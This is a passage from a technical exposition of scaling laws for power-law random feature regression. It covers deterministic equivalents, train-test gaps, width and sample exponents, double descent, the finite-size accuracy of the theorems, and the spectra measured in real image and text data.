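c = (1/(1 − γ)) · (1/P) Σ_i λ_i M_i / ((λ_i + κ)(λ_i + κ′))

γ = (1/P) Σ_i λ_i² / ((λ_i + κ)(λ_i + κ′))

The derivation has four steps.

1. Write Σ̂ = Λ^(1/2) Z Λ^(1/2), where Z is the sample covariance of P standard Gaussian vectors, and expand both resolvents in powers of Z.
2. Average over Z. The average links factors of Z to each other, and in large matrices the terms with crossing links vanish.
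3. Add up the terms in which no link reaches across M. The averages to the left and right of M are independent, and the result is h_j(p) h_j(p′) M_j.
4. Add up the terms in which a link does reach across M. Whatever lies under such a link enters only through a trace, and that is a trace of the same two-point product. The unknown therefore appears on both sides of a linear equation, whose solution contains the factor 1/(1 − γ).

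The formula gives 0.5/(1 − 0.172) = 0.604 when all eigenvalues equal 1, v = 2P, M is the identity and p = p′ = 1. Differentiation gave the same value for Q(−1)², while squaring R gave 0.5.

Setting M = Λ gives the test loss. Label noise of variance σ² can come in by a trick: add one more input direction whose eigenvalue goes to zero while its target energy stays fixed at σ². No finite run can learn it, so it acts like noise. The result, including the noise in the test labels, is

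test loss (p, p′) = ( Σ_j λ_j b_j² h_j(p) h_j(p′) + σ²/(p p′) ) / (1 − γ(p, p′))

The numerator is the error of a prediction averaged over many training sets, plus σ². The denominator accounts for a feedback loop. The weights are sums of training inputs multiplied by past errors. Since the inputs are random, these sums fluctuate in proportion to the errors, and the fluctuations produce more error. γ is the strength of one round of this loop.

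Because M can be chosen freely, the analysis also covers a test set whose covariance Λ′ differs from that of the training data. Atanasov and colleagues recover the known end-of-training formulas for this case and extend them to all training times. If Λ′ is diagonal, with entries λ′_j, the numerator's λ_j b_j² becomes λ′_j b_j² and a second term appears, equal to the ordinary test loss times (1/P) Σ_i λ_i λ′_i / ((λ_i + κ)(λ_i + κ′)). A direction with small variance in the training data but large variance in the test data can therefore dominate the loss.

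### How the gap between training and test loss grows

The factor m also links the two losses. In the transformed variables,

training loss (p, p′) = m(p) m(p′) · test loss (p, p′)

The model's error on a training example is lower than it would be if that example had been left out of training. Each earlier error on the example changed the weights by a multiple of the example's input, and that change still reduces the error. The factor m is the accumulated effect of these changes.

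The gap is easiest to calculate when label noise makes up most of the loss and the model has learned far fewer than P directions. Then

test loss − training loss ≈ (2σ²/P) Σ_j (1 − e^(-λ_j T))

The sum is a soft count of the directions learned so far. For α = 1 it equals about √(πT). With 10,000 examples, the gap is about 0.35 percent of σ² at T = 100 and 3.5 percent at T = 10,000. Overfitting therefore grows gradually, at the rate the cutoff moves through the spectrum. In the one-pass limit, where P is infinite, m equals 1 and there is no gap.

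Small batches drawn repeatedly from the same training set add SGD noise. The Volterra equation splits into two, with χ = η/B:

training loss(T) = F̂(T) + χ ∫₀^T K̂(T − s) · training loss(s) ds

test loss(T) = F(T) + χ ∫₀^T K(T − s) · training loss(s) ds

F̂ and F are the two gradient-descent curves. The training loss appears in both integrals because the errors on the training examples are what generates the noise. The kernels K̂(T) = Tr[Σ̂² e^(-2TΣ̂)] and K(T) = Tr[ΛΣ̂ e^(-2TΣ̂)] each contain a single function of Σ̂, so the ordinary equivalent is enough for them. Their Laplace transforms, with 2p as the transform variable, are half of

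K: Σ_j λ_j²/(λ_j + κ)

K̂: Σ_j λ_j²/(λ_j + κ) + κ df(κ)²/P

Setting p to zero in the second line gives the total feedback on the training loss, (χ/2) Tr Λ. This equals the one-pass value at small learning rates, so reusing data hardly changes the largest stable learning rate.

When P < v and the labels can be fitted exactly, SGD noise falls to zero along with the training loss. Every SGD update is a linear combination of training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels, so SGD ends at the same weights as gradient descent. In one-pass SGD with noisy labels, SGD noise keeps the loss elevated while the learning rate is constant.

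These equations describe training at small learning rates, and Atanasov and colleagues also drop a noise term that they estimate to be small. Rather than proving again that the simplified equations describe real SGD in high dimensions, they rely on earlier work for that claim.

### Samples and width together

Now put the compression back, so that the model has d weights and P examples. Each source of randomness contributes a factor,

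m_P = 1 − df(κ)/P and m_d = 1 − df(κ)/d

and the two are coupled through

p = κ m_P m_d

which is again one equation for one unknown κ at each p. In dynamical mean-field theory m_P and m_d appear as response functions. The first measures how the error on a training example reacts to an earlier push on that error, and the second does the same for the gradient of a trained weight. Atanasov and colleagues show that they are the reciprocals of the S-transforms of the two random matrices, so the physics route and the free-probability route compute the same numbers.

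Early in training, the model has learned only a few directions, and m_P m_d is close to 1 − df(κ)(1/P + 1/d). The corrections for finite model size and finite data therefore scale as 1/d and 1/P, respectively, for any task. Late in training, p goes to zero and one factor must vanish, which is m_d if d < P and m_P if P < d. κ then settles where df(κ) equals the smaller of d and P, which sets the trained model's resolution.

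Ignoring constants, the model resolves directions up to an index of about min(T^(1/(2α)), P, d), where T is the training time, P is the number of examples and d is the width. The limit set by training time grows much more slowly than the limit set by data. With α = 1, increasing the index tenfold takes ten times as many examples, ten times the width and a hundred times the training time.

Reusing data can therefore lower the loss. One pass through P examples at a constant learning rate and batch size gives T proportional to P. For α = 1 and β = 0.25, the loss after that pass is of order P^(-0.75). If the labels are clean and the model is wide, repeated passes can increase T to P² and reduce the loss to order P^(-1.5). Label noise changes this conclusion, as discussed below.

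The equation for κ doesn't change if we exchange P and d, because this only transposes the P × d matrix of training features that the training dynamics depend on, and the transposed matrix has the same distribution of singular values. The test loss does change. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and clean labels, a model with 50 weights trained on 100 examples ends with a test loss of about 0.022, while one with 100 weights trained on 50 examples ends at about 0.017. The eigenvalues have the same distribution in both cases, so no formula that uses only the eigenvalues could predict both losses.

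### Which exponent holds for the width?

Published formulas disagree on how the loss of a fully trained model falls with its width when data are unlimited. Paquette and colleagues derived a loss floor with exponent min(2α + 2β − 1, 2α). A dynamical mean-field analysis of the same model gives min(2α + 2β − 1, 4α), which is also the exponent for the number of examples. The two formulas agree when 2β ≤ 1, so simulations with a hard target can't show which is right. For an easy target with α = β = 1, the first gives 2 and the second gives 3.

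We can settle the matter with the two-point equivalent. Letting P go to infinity and then p and p′ go to zero gives two terms,

Σ_j λ_j b_j² κ²/(λ_j + κ)² + Σ_j λ_j b_j² κλ_j/(λ_j + κ)²

with df(κ) = d. Their sum is κ Σ_j λ_j b_j²/(λ_j + κ), which is exactly the earlier floor. The first term is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of infinitely many models with different draws of W. The second is the variance between those models. In a strong direction the first term is of order κ² and the second of order κ, and κ is of order d^(-2α). The exponent with 4α therefore describes the bias alone, and a single trained network has the exponent with 2α.

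For α = β = 1 and d = 1,000, the floor is about 4.1 × 10^(-6), and its bias part is only 3.0 × 10^(-9). Using the wrong exponent underestimates the loss by a factor of more than 1,000.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* arrives at the same two exponents by free probability. The limits, for clean labels and 2α > 1, are:

| What limits the loss | Single model | Average of infinitely many models |
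|---|---|---|
| Training time T | T^(-(2α+2β−1)/(2α)) | same |
| Width d, with P much larger | d^(-min(2α+2β−1, 2α)) | d^(-min(2α+2β−1, 4α)) |
| Examples P, with d unlimited | P^(-min(2α+2β−1, 4α)) | same |

Sample size and width affect the loss differently. With clean labels, fluctuations from the choice of examples are proportional to the remaining error, so they multiply the loss by a constant. Fluctuations from W are proportional to the target's coefficients in the strong directions, and those coefficients don't shrink as the model improves.

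A wide but finite model trained on few examples also pays for the randomness of W, through an additional term of order (P/d) P^(-min(2α+2β−1, 2α)). If 2β > 1, this term takes over at a number of examples of order

d^(1/(1 + min(2β−1, 2α)))

For α = β = 1, this crossover is at √d examples. With a width of 10,000, the randomness of W therefore becomes the main source of error at roughly 100 examples, even though the model has 100 times as many weights as examples. *Scaling and renormalization* simulated a model with width 1,000, input dimension 10,000 and 2α = 1.5, for which the predicted crossover is at about 16 examples. Beyond that point, most of the measured loss was variance between random draws of the features.

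### Several models or one wider model

Averaging the predictions of E models with independent draws of W divides the variance by E and does not change the bias. Training them takes as much compute as training one model E times as wide.

When width limits the loss and 2β < 1 < 2α, the bias makes up a fraction (1 − 2β)/(2α) of the loss floor. For α = 1 and β = 0.25, that fraction is one quarter. Averaging two models then reduces the floor to 62.5 percent, while doubling the width reduces it to 35 percent. Averaging more models can't reduce it below 25 percent, a level that a single model reaches at about 2.5 times the width. For easy targets, nearly all of the floor is variance, so averaging E models divides the loss by about E, while making one model E times wider divides it by E^(2α). In both cases, widening a model E times reduces the loss more than averaging E models, as long as 2α > 1.

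Averaging models appears to help more when the amount of data limits performance. *Scaling and renormalization* shows that the average of infinitely many finite-width models, each trained with ridge λ, acts like a single regression on the original inputs with a somewhat larger ridge. When P < d and λ goes to zero, the extra ridge also goes to zero, and the average matches an infinitely wide model, which is the best that widening could achieve.

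### What happens if training never stops

Gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest weights that minimize the training loss. Ridge regression gives the same weights in the limit of zero penalty, so statisticians call this solution ridgeless regression. The formulas for p → 0 must therefore agree with those for ridgeless regression, and they do. For d < P and d < v,

final test loss = (floor + σ²) / (1 − d/P)

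where the floor is the one for infinite data. For P < d and P < v, with df(κ) = P and with γ taken at p = p′ = 0,

final test loss = (Σ_j λ_j b_j² κ²/(λ_j + κ)² + σ²) / (1 − γ) + (κ Σ_j λ_j b_j²/(λ_j + κ) + σ²) · (P/d)/(1 − P/d)

Both expressions diverge at d = P. For P = 100, α = 1, β = 0.25, a very large v and clean labels, they give:

| Width d | Final training loss | Final test loss |
|---|---|---|
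| 25 | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.0054 | 0.022 |
| 90 | 0.0005 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 0 | diverges |
| 110 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0026 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.0022 |

As the model gets wider, the test loss falls, rises to a peak where the model can just fit every training example, and falls again, a pattern called double descent. At the peak there is only one way to fit the training set, and it usually requires very large weights. Wider models have many ways to fit it, and gradient descent ends at one with small weights. The labels here contain no noise, but the part of the target that the features can't express acts like noise.

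The peak's shape depends on how we choose the random features. If the columns of W are perpendicular, the term with P/d shrinks by a factor of (1 − d/v)/(1 − P/v), so it disappears when the model's width d equals the data dimension v. With several random layers, there is one such term for each layer and a separate peak wherever a layer's width equals P. *Scaling and renormalization* finds that if a layer's random weights are correlated, with a covariance spectrum that falls faster than 1/j, the variance no longer shrinks as the layer gets wider.

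The peak takes time to form. Suppose all data eigenvalues equal 1, there is no compression, and v = P, which is where the peak lies in this case. At long times the label noise adds about

σ² (0.66 √T − 0.5)

to the test loss. This is 1.6σ² at T = 10, 6.1σ² at T = 100 and 66σ² at T = 10,000. If v is half or twice P, the addition never exceeds σ². The difference comes from the smallest eigenvalues of Σ̂, which reach down to zero when v = P. Gradient descent fits the noise along these directions last, and the weights it needs are the largest. A short run on the same data may show no peak at all.

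Stopping early matters for power-law data too, even far from any peak. For an infinitely wide model trained on noisy labels, while the number of learned directions is much smaller than P,

test loss − σ² ≈ Γ(1 + q)(2T)^(-q)/(2α + 2β − 1) + (σ²/P) Σ_j (1 − e^(-λ_j T))²

with q = (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α). The first term is the one-pass gradient-descent curve and the second is the noise that the model has fitted so far. With α = 1, β = 0.25, σ² = 1 and 10,000 examples, the sum is smallest at T ≈ 950, where it is about 0.005. Training to completion brings it to (2α − 1)σ² = 1, about 190 times as much, and more data would not lower this final value. More generally, the best stopping time grows as P^(α/(α+β)), and the loss there falls as P^(-(2α+2β−1)/(2α+2β)), which is P^(-0.6) in this example. With clean labels the same model could reach P^(-1.5) by training on.

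## How accurate are the predictions at finite size, in theorems and in simulations?

Every formula so far comes from a limit of infinitely large matrices. A real model has finite width and finitely many examples, so its measured loss will differ from the predicted one. Part of the difference is chance, because the loss for a single draw of W and the data differs from the average over draws. Another part comes from the deterministic equivalent, which approximates that average. The power laws derived by hand in turn approximate the deterministic equivalent, and in simulations this is the least accurate step.

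At very small sizes, the floor formula can be exactly right on average but useless for predicting an individual model's loss floor. With d = 1, v = 2 and data eigenvalues 1 and 1/4, the condition df(κ) = 1 gives κ = 1/2. The formula then predicts that 1/3 of the target's energy in the first direction and 2/3 of its energy in the second remain unlearned. The exact average over all draws of W gives the same fractions, but a single draw can produce a floor anywhere between zero and the whole initial loss.

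### Why power-law data strain the usual limit

The classical theorems use the proportional limit, in which v, d and the number of examples P grow together at fixed ratios. They work because every random sum in the derivation has many terms of similar size. One such sum is the squared length of an input, Σ_j λ_j z_j². With 10,000 equal eigenvalues, its standard deviation is 1.4 percent of its mean. With λ_j = j^(-2), the standard deviation is 89 percent of the mean however large v is, because the first direction accounts for 61 percent of the input's variance. The same problem arises whenever 2α > 1, because the eigenvalues then have a finite sum and adding dimensions barely improves the averaging.

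The deterministic equivalent still works for such data because its derivation needs a different quantity, yᵀQy, to be close to its mean, where y is the removed column. Q gives weak directions more weight, so each direction with an eigenvalue above κ contributes about equally. For α = 1 and a ridge near zero, the standard deviation of yᵀQy is about 14 percent of its mean at width 100 and 1.4 percent at width 10,000. This ratio falls as the model resolves more directions, whatever the dimension of the data.

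A typical limit theorem shows that the error goes to zero as the matrices grow, but the loss goes to zero too, so a useful theorem has to bound the error relative to the loss. For α = β = 1 and d = 1,000, the loss starts at 1.08 and has a floor of about 4 × 10^(-6). An error of 0.001 would hardly matter at the start of training, but it is more than 200 times the floor.

The deterministic equivalent also has to hold for z very close to zero, because the late loss depends on eigenvalues of order d^(-2α). *The anisotropic local law for sample covariance matrices under quadratic-form concentration* (2026) gives a deterministic equivalent that stays accurate when z is close to the eigenvalues, but its theorem assumes that |z| stays above a fixed constant as the matrix grows and that the spectrum has well-behaved edges. In PLRF with α = 1, the smallest positive eigenvalue is about 6 × 10^(-7) at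 width 1,000 and shrinks further as the model widens, so the theorem can help with early training at most.

Paquette and colleagues note that ridge regression needs the resolvent only at negative z, whereas the loss curve of SGD needs it at essentially all z. The resolvent is much easier to control at negative z because H has no negative eigenvalues. This is probably why the theorems for ridge regression are much more developed than those for training.

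### Theorems in the proportional limit

*High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares* (Collins-Woodfin and Paquette, 2023) proves that the loss of one-pass SGD approaches the solution of a Volterra equation as the dimension grows. The theorem allows a general data covariance and a learning rate that does not shrink to zero. The number of samples (equal to the number of steps) grows in proportion to the dimension.

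For PLRF, whether the proportional limit covers enough steps depends on α. When 2α < 1, training to the loss floor takes on the order of d steps, so the limit covers the whole curve. When 2α > 1, it takes on the order of d^(2α) steps. At α = 1 and d = 1,000, that is about a million steps, while the limit covers some multiple of a thousand. The errors in the theorem vanish with dimension, but as explained above, they can still be large relative to a loss that also vanishes.

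Bordelon and colleagues derived their mean-field equations in the proportional limit and in a second limit, where v goes to infinity first and d and P are large but finite. The equations have the same structure in both, which suggests that the formulas do not depend on the artificial ratios of the proportional limit. In the second limit, the loss still varies between draws of the data and of W. Its variance falls as 1/P + 1/d, so quadrupling both P and d halves the standard deviation. They plot this spread alongside their simulations because a formula for the typical loss can't predict which way a particular run will deviate.

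*Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) also finds, for Gaussian features with power-law eigenvalues, that the test loss of a large system is sharply peaked around its typical value throughout training. Both calculations use methods from physics and do not bound the error at a given size.

### Bounds that do not involve the data dimension

A dimension-free bound limits the gap between the loss and the formula's prediction at a given width, number of examples and ridge. It does not depend on the data dimension, which may even be infinite. Cheng and Montanari proved such a bound in 2022 for ridge regression on the inputs themselves, and Misiakiewicz and Saeed proved one in 2024 for kernel regression, which corresponds to an infinitely wide model.

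*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) extends these results to models of finite width. Each feature is a function of the input x and a random weight vector w, for example tanh(⟨w, x⟩), so features can be nonlinear. The eigenvalues of that function replace λ_j. The effective ridge solves λ = κ m_P m_d from the previous section, where λ is now the ridge. With unlimited data, the loss formula becomes the floor formula.

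The theorem says that, with high probability,

|loss − formula| ≤ C · E · formula

where the loss is the excess test loss averaged over the label noise, C is a constant and E is approximately P^(-1/2) + d^(-1/2), up to powers of logarithms. This is the relative bound that small losses require. Ignoring the constant and the logarithms, d = 1,000 and plentiful data mean an error of about 3 percent of the floor, even if the floor is 4 × 10^(-6). The bound also holds for any fixed target, whereas many earlier results had to assume that the target's coefficients were random.

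The logarithms matter in practice. E contains a width-dependent term of at least (log d)^(7/2)/√d, which is about 10 at d = 1,000,000. With C = 1, the bound on the relative error stays above 100 percent until the width reaches about two billion. The theorem therefore establishes how fast the error shrinks, but we need simulations to learn how large it is at practical model sizes.

Defilippis and colleagues make three assumptions that restrict the theorem:

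- **Concentration.** Any weighted sum of squares and products of the features must stay close to its mean, with exponentially rare exceptions. Independent Gaussian features satisfy this, as do independent features with similarly light tails.
- **A positive ridge.** The bound gets worse as the ridge shrinks. For power-law spectra and a width of at least P, the error still vanishes for ridges down to P^(-(2α+1/12)). At α = 1 and P = 10,000 this is about 5 × 10^(-9), and κ has already settled near 2.5 × 10^(-8) by then, so little is lost. Models trained with exactly zero ridge need a longer argument, with a slower rate.
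- **A bounded ratio.** The sum Σ_j λ_j b_j²/(λ_j + κ) may exceed κ Σ_j λ_j b_j²/(λ_j + κ)² by no more than a constant factor.

The concentration assumption excludes many ordinary networks. Let x be a standard Gaussian and consider the feature (x² − 1)/√2, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. The chance that its square exceeds 101 is about 1 in 10,000, while for x itself the chance is about 10^(-23). The quadratic feature's tails are too heavy for the assumption, and the eigenfunctions of a tanh network with Gaussian inputs are polynomials of increasing degree. Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear settings violate the assumption, and they expect that the method of Misiakiewicz and Saeed could relax it for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere or a hypercube. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues,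 2026) proves a similar theorem for a student model trained on a teacher model's labels. It keeps the same assumption and leaves relaxing it to future work.

Some power laws violate the bounded-ratio condition, although Defilippis and colleagues list power laws among the cases that satisfy it. The ratio equals the loss floor divided by its bias part, which the previous section compared. As the model grows, the ratio stays bounded if 2β < 1 but grows without limit if 2β > 1. For α = β = 1 and d = 1,000, it is about 1,400. The constant C therefore grows with model size for easy targets, and the theorem as stated does not guarantee the full rate for them.

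If the formula is accurate, it can answer questions that cruder bounds leave open, such as how wide a model must be to learn from noisy labels as fast as an infinitely wide one. For α = 1 and β = 0.75, Defilippis and colleagues' formula gives a width of order P^0.43, while an earlier upper bound by Rudi and Rosasco gave P^0.64. For a million examples, that is about 370 features instead of 7,200, ignoring constants. At the smaller width, the distortion term from the phase analysis drops to the level of the other errors.

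### What the theorems leave out about training

Ridge regression solves a single optimization problem, so it does not give a loss curve. But a ridge of λ acts roughly like stopping gradient descent at time 1/λ, so the ridge theorems support the forcing function, though they do not cover SGD noise. For α = 1 and β = 2, Paquette and colleagues' comparison gives a loss of order P^(-2) for ridge regression with a ridge of 1/P, and P^(-1.5) for one-pass SGD on the same number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the two differ by a factor of about 100.

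*Scaling Laws in Linear Regression* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds for SGD itself, on the loss of a randomly projected linear model after one pass. The bounds hold at every width and sample size, and they differ only by a constant factor that depends on the decay of the eigenvalues. The tightest version averages over random targets. As Paquette and colleagues point out, the result also requires label noise of order 1 and a very small learning rate, so it does not cover the noise-driven phases. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) proves similar bounds for batch sizes that change during training, for one pass and for several. Bounds up to a constant factor determine the exponents, but a predicted curve could still be wrong by, for example, a factor of 5 at every step.

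The unproved step in predicting the whole loss curve of PLRF is replacing the resolvent of H with its deterministic equivalent. Paquette and colleagues justify this step with numerical evidence. They remark that the difference between the two provably goes to zero in fixed directions, but that the scaling laws need a more precise error estimate.

Their proof that the four-term law matches the deterministic Volterra equation up to constant factors requires:

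- a learning rate and batch size at most half as large as stability allows
- 2α + 2β > 1 and α > 1/4
- β < 1 + 2α, which the authors call purely technical
- values of α and β away from the boundaries between phases, where logarithms can appear

They expect the result to hold for all 2α + 2β > 1, and their numerical results support this.

### Simulated loss curves

Paquette and colleagues ran one-pass SGD on PLRF at 13 widths from 200 to 12,800, for 32 pairs of α and β. They report that the solution of the deterministic Volterra equation matches the SGD curves at every width. The match also holds for targets whose coefficients grow with the index, with β between −0.2 and 0. Their plots span many orders of magnitude, so a difference of a few percent would be hard to see. Even so, the match at width 200 is far better than the theorems would lead us to expect.

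To test the exponents, they used the methods that Hoffmann and colleagues applied to language models. At each of many compute budgets, they found the lowest loss among the 13 widths, then fitted a power law to these minima. They estimated the best width as either the width with the lowest loss or the width at the minimum of a parabola fitted to loss against width on logarithmic axes.

| Exponents | Quantity | Predicted | Measured |
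|---|---|---|---|
| α = β = 0.7 | loss against compute | 0.643 | 0.648 |
| α = β = 0.7 | best width against compute | 0.5 | 0.508, 0.525 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.7 | loss against compute | 0.5 | 0.515 |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.7 | best width against compute | 0.5 | 0.551, 0.565 |

The values in the first two rows follow from the predicted 0.643, since Paquette and colleagues describe this case only as the boundary between Phases II and III. Both cases lie on phase boundaries, which the theorem excludes, but the agreement is still good.

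The exponent of the loss is easier to measure than the exponent of the best width. Near the best width, the loss hardly changes with width, so a small error in the loss can move the apparent optimum a lot. The simulated widths are also 33 to 50 percent apart, which makes the optimum harder to locate. For α = 0.5 and β = 0.7, narrowing the range of compute budgets from 10^6–10^8 to 2 × 10^6–5 × 10^7 moved the fitted width exponent from 0.51 to 0.58. Estimates of the best ratio of model size to data from similar fits to language models could have the same problem.

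Defilippis and colleagues checked their ridge formula on synthetic data with 500 examples. The target was the error function applied to the input's projection onto one direction, with noise added to the labels. The features were tanh units whose weights had an extra component along one direction. The simulated losses followed the formula closely across widths and ridge strengths. These features violate the theorem's concentration assumption, so the formula appears to be accurate well beyond the cases the theorem covers.

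*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) simulates one pass and several passes over the data, with 10,000 input dimensions, label noise of variance 1 and, in the notation used here, α = 1 and β = −0.25. The formulas of the previous section predict a loss of order P^(-1/4) after one pass and P^(-1/3) after the best number of passes. Repeated passes scaled better as long as the number of examples was small compared with d^1.5. With more examples than that, width limited the loss, which fell with width at about the predicted exponent of −0.5 for both methods. The simulation went through the examples in order in every pass, while the theory assumes random draws, but this did not visibly change the scaling. Below a certain number of passes, a reused example was as good as a fresh one.

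### Accurate curves with drifting exponents

The numerical curve and its asymptotic exponent can differ greatly in accuracy. Paquette and colleagues showed this without running SGD. They solved the deterministic Volterra equation for widths spaced 5 percent apart and measured the exponents in a window that they moved from small to large compute budgets. Between 2 × 10^4 and 2 × 10^7 operations, the loss exponent drifted from 0.440 to 0.413 and the width exponent from 0.450 to 0.575. The calculation has no random noise, so the drift is a property of the prediction itself. For a thousand times more compute, the recommended width would be 22 times larger with a width exponent of 0.450 and 53 times larger with 0.575.

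The floor formula shows where such drift comes from. For α = 1 and unlimited v, the floor is κ Σ_j j^(-2β)/(1 + κj²), and for 2β > 1 it should fall as d^(-2). For finite d, the sum has not yet reached its limiting value, and we can calculate the exponent that someone would measure near a given width:

| Width d | Local exponent, β = 0.75 | Local exponent, β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.94 | 1.83 |
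| 1,000 | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.99 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

At β = 0.55, close to the boundary at β = 1/2, the exponent comes within 0.01 of its limit only at a width of about 24 billion. The formula that produced these numbers can still be accurate at width 1,000.

In simulations by Paquette and colleagues, the exponents measured from SGD, the Volterra equation and the four-term law were also still changing after a full day of computing on one A100 GPU. They suggest this may be a warning about scaling laws fitted to experiments. For α = 0.7 and β = 1.2, the four-term law with its constants predicted the size of the measured exponents and the direction of their drift. Near the boundary between Phases IVa and IVb, the drift can last over extremely long ranges of compute.

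It is hard to say how wide a model must be for the asymptotic exponents to apply. In a footnote, Paquette and colleagues suggest that a width above 1,000 seems to be enough in all phases if an error of 0.05 in the exponent is acceptable. They are more cautious in discussing Phase IV, where they say that quantitative agreement with the theory needs widths larger than they could simulate. Anyone who has estimates of α, β and the learning rate can avoid the problem by solving the Volterra equation at the actual width, which takes little compute, instead of using the asymptotic exponents.

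### Continuous time and the dropped noise term

Paquette and colleagues' equation treats each step of SGD exactly. Atanasov and colleagues, who also handle reused data, simplify it twice. In the one-step rule derived earlier, the sampling noise added along an eigenvector is

(η²λ²/B)(R + ρ²)

where λ is the eigenvalue, R the loss and ρ² the part of the loss in that direction. They drop ρ². They also let the learning rate go to zero at a fixed ratio η/B, which turns the steps into continuous time.

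The ratio of the dropped part to the rest of the noise is ρ²/R, the share of the loss in this direction. This share is tiny when the loss is spread over many directions, as in the proportional limit. For power-law data, it can be large at the start of training, such as 83 percent for the first direction when α = 1 and β = 1/2. Later, the strong directions are nearly fitted and the loss is spread over many weak ones, so the dropped part hardly matters. Atanasov and colleagues justify the omission with essentially this argument.

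The omission also changes the decay rate of the error in each direction by a fraction of about ηλ/(2B). For η = 0.5 and B = 1, the change is 25 percent for an eigenvalue of λ = 1 and 0.25 percent for λ = 0.01. Because the change shrinks with the eigenvalue, the late power law keeps its exponent.

The largest stable learning rate is much more sensitive. For batch size 1, the three versions of the equation give these limits:

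| Equation | One direction with eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalues j^(-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact steps | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Noise term dropped | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Noise term dropped, continuous time | 2.00 | 1.22 |

At η = 0.7, the loss in the single-direction example grows, as an earlier section showed. Without the dropped term, it would appear to shrink by 42 percent per step. Larger batches make the dropped term harmless, but the continuous-time approximation still doesn't predict the point at which ordinary gradient descent overshoots and diverges.

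For a small learning rate, all three versions give nearly the same curve. In Phases I to III, however, the best learning rate for a given compute budget is the largest stable one, and the simplified equations are least reliable there. To predict one-pass training at that rate, we should use the discrete equation with all its terms.

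## Do real data have the spectra and the Gaussian behaviour that the theory assumes?

The derivations so far assume that the eigenvalues fall as a power law and that the features behave like Gaussian variables. Every formula relies on the Gaussian assumption, but only the exponents and phases derived by hand depend on the power law, through α and β. The numerical recipe for the loss curve works with any list of eigenvalues.

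### Measured spectra

The oldest measurements on photographs are of the power at each spatial frequency, which is how strongly the brightness varies at a given fineness of detail. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) finds that the power falls with frequency k roughly as k^(-2), over more than a factor of ten in k. If the statistics are the same everywhere in an image, the eigenvectors of the covariance are waves, and this power law gives an eigenvalue exponent. In two dimensions the number of waves with frequency below k grows as k², so a wave of frequency k has rank j ∝ k² and eigenvalue ∝ k^(-2) ∝ j^(-1).

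This gives 2α = 1, which is the high-dimensional line that separates the phases, so small changes in the measured slope move the data from one side to the other. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a set of photographs with a slope of 1.81 instead of 2, which would give 2α ≈ 0.9. Converting every image to pure black and white barely changed the slope, to 1.80.

Covariance eigenvalues computed directly from pixels fall faster than this. Karimian, Mohades and Lederer (2026), in *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?*, cut random square patches out of images and fitted a line to the logarithm of the eigenvalue against the logarithm of its rank. The slopes, which correspond to 2α, depend on the patch size:

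| Images | 8 × 8 pixels | 16 × 16 pixels | 32 × 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) | 1.82 | 1.57 | not measured |
| DIV2K (high-resolution photographs) | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.27 |
| BSDS500 (photographs) | 1.64 | 1.40 | 1.24 |

The exponent approaches 1 as the patches grow, as the frequency argument suggests. A single power law fits better than an exponential decay, whose squared error on the logarithms is 2.4 to 20 times larger. A broken power law, which switches to a steeper exponent at some rank, fits even better for every set of images. In 16 × 16 patches from BSDS500, the exponent is 1.26 up to about rank 100 and 2.41 beyond it. The smallest eigenvalues fall off faster still, probably because optical blur and image compression remove fine detail.

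Such a bend would be visible in a loss curve. Gradient descent reaches rank j at a training time T of about 1/λ_j. Training 100 times longer therefore multiplies the highest rank reached by about 39 before the bend, but only by about 7 after it. If the target energy beyond rank j follows one power law throughout, the loss exponent drops by nearly half at the bend.

Whole images have similar spectra. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, studied five image collections, from handwritten digits to faces. In all five, the eigenvalues follow a power law with an exponent between 1 and 1.5 from about rank 10, and the power law then ends abruptly. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) also describes the decay for faces and ImageNet patches as only roughly a power law.

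The blog post *Does Natural Data Really Have a Power-Law Spectrum?* applies a stricter test by comparing the whole density of sample eigenvalues with the density that random matrix theory predicts for exact power-law data. The match is poor for raw CIFAR-10 images, whose eigenvalues fall off more like a geometric sequence. After a random map to 10,000 dimensions followed by a ReLU, the same images agree well with the prediction for an exponent of 1.22. At small eigenvalues, the density still oscillates slightly around the prediction, about once per factor of ten in the eigenvalue. If these oscillations are real, the loss would also oscillate slightly in log T, as in the earlier example with exponentially decaying eigenvalues.

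The disagreement about CIFAR-10 is mostly about which ranks to include. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* reports an almost perfectly straight log-log spectrum for the raw images, with a slope of −1.35, but this covers only ranks 11 to 200 out of 3,072. With eigenvalues j^(-1.35), the cutoff passes through those ranks between T ≈ 25 and T ≈ 1,300, so the measured spectrum supports a power-law loss curve over that period. By T ≈ 50,000 the cutoff would have passed all 3,072 directions, so a forecast for that time cannot rely on a power law.

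The evidence for text is weaker. The blog post gave each distinct token in a sample of Wikipedia articles an embedding vector, applied a ReLU and found a spectral exponent of about 1. Every occurrence of a token contributes the same vector, so the covariance is a sum over distinct tokens, weighted by how often each occurs. Word frequencies fall roughly as one over their rank (Zipf's law), so word counts alone would produce this exponent. Inside a language model, a word's vector also depends on its context, so the spectrum there could be quite different.

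*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) finds a different kind of power law in Wikipedia text, where the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls about as n^(-0.94) up to n ≈ 32. This exponent describes decay with distance in the text, so it can't be used in place of 2α.

### How a finite sample distorts the tail

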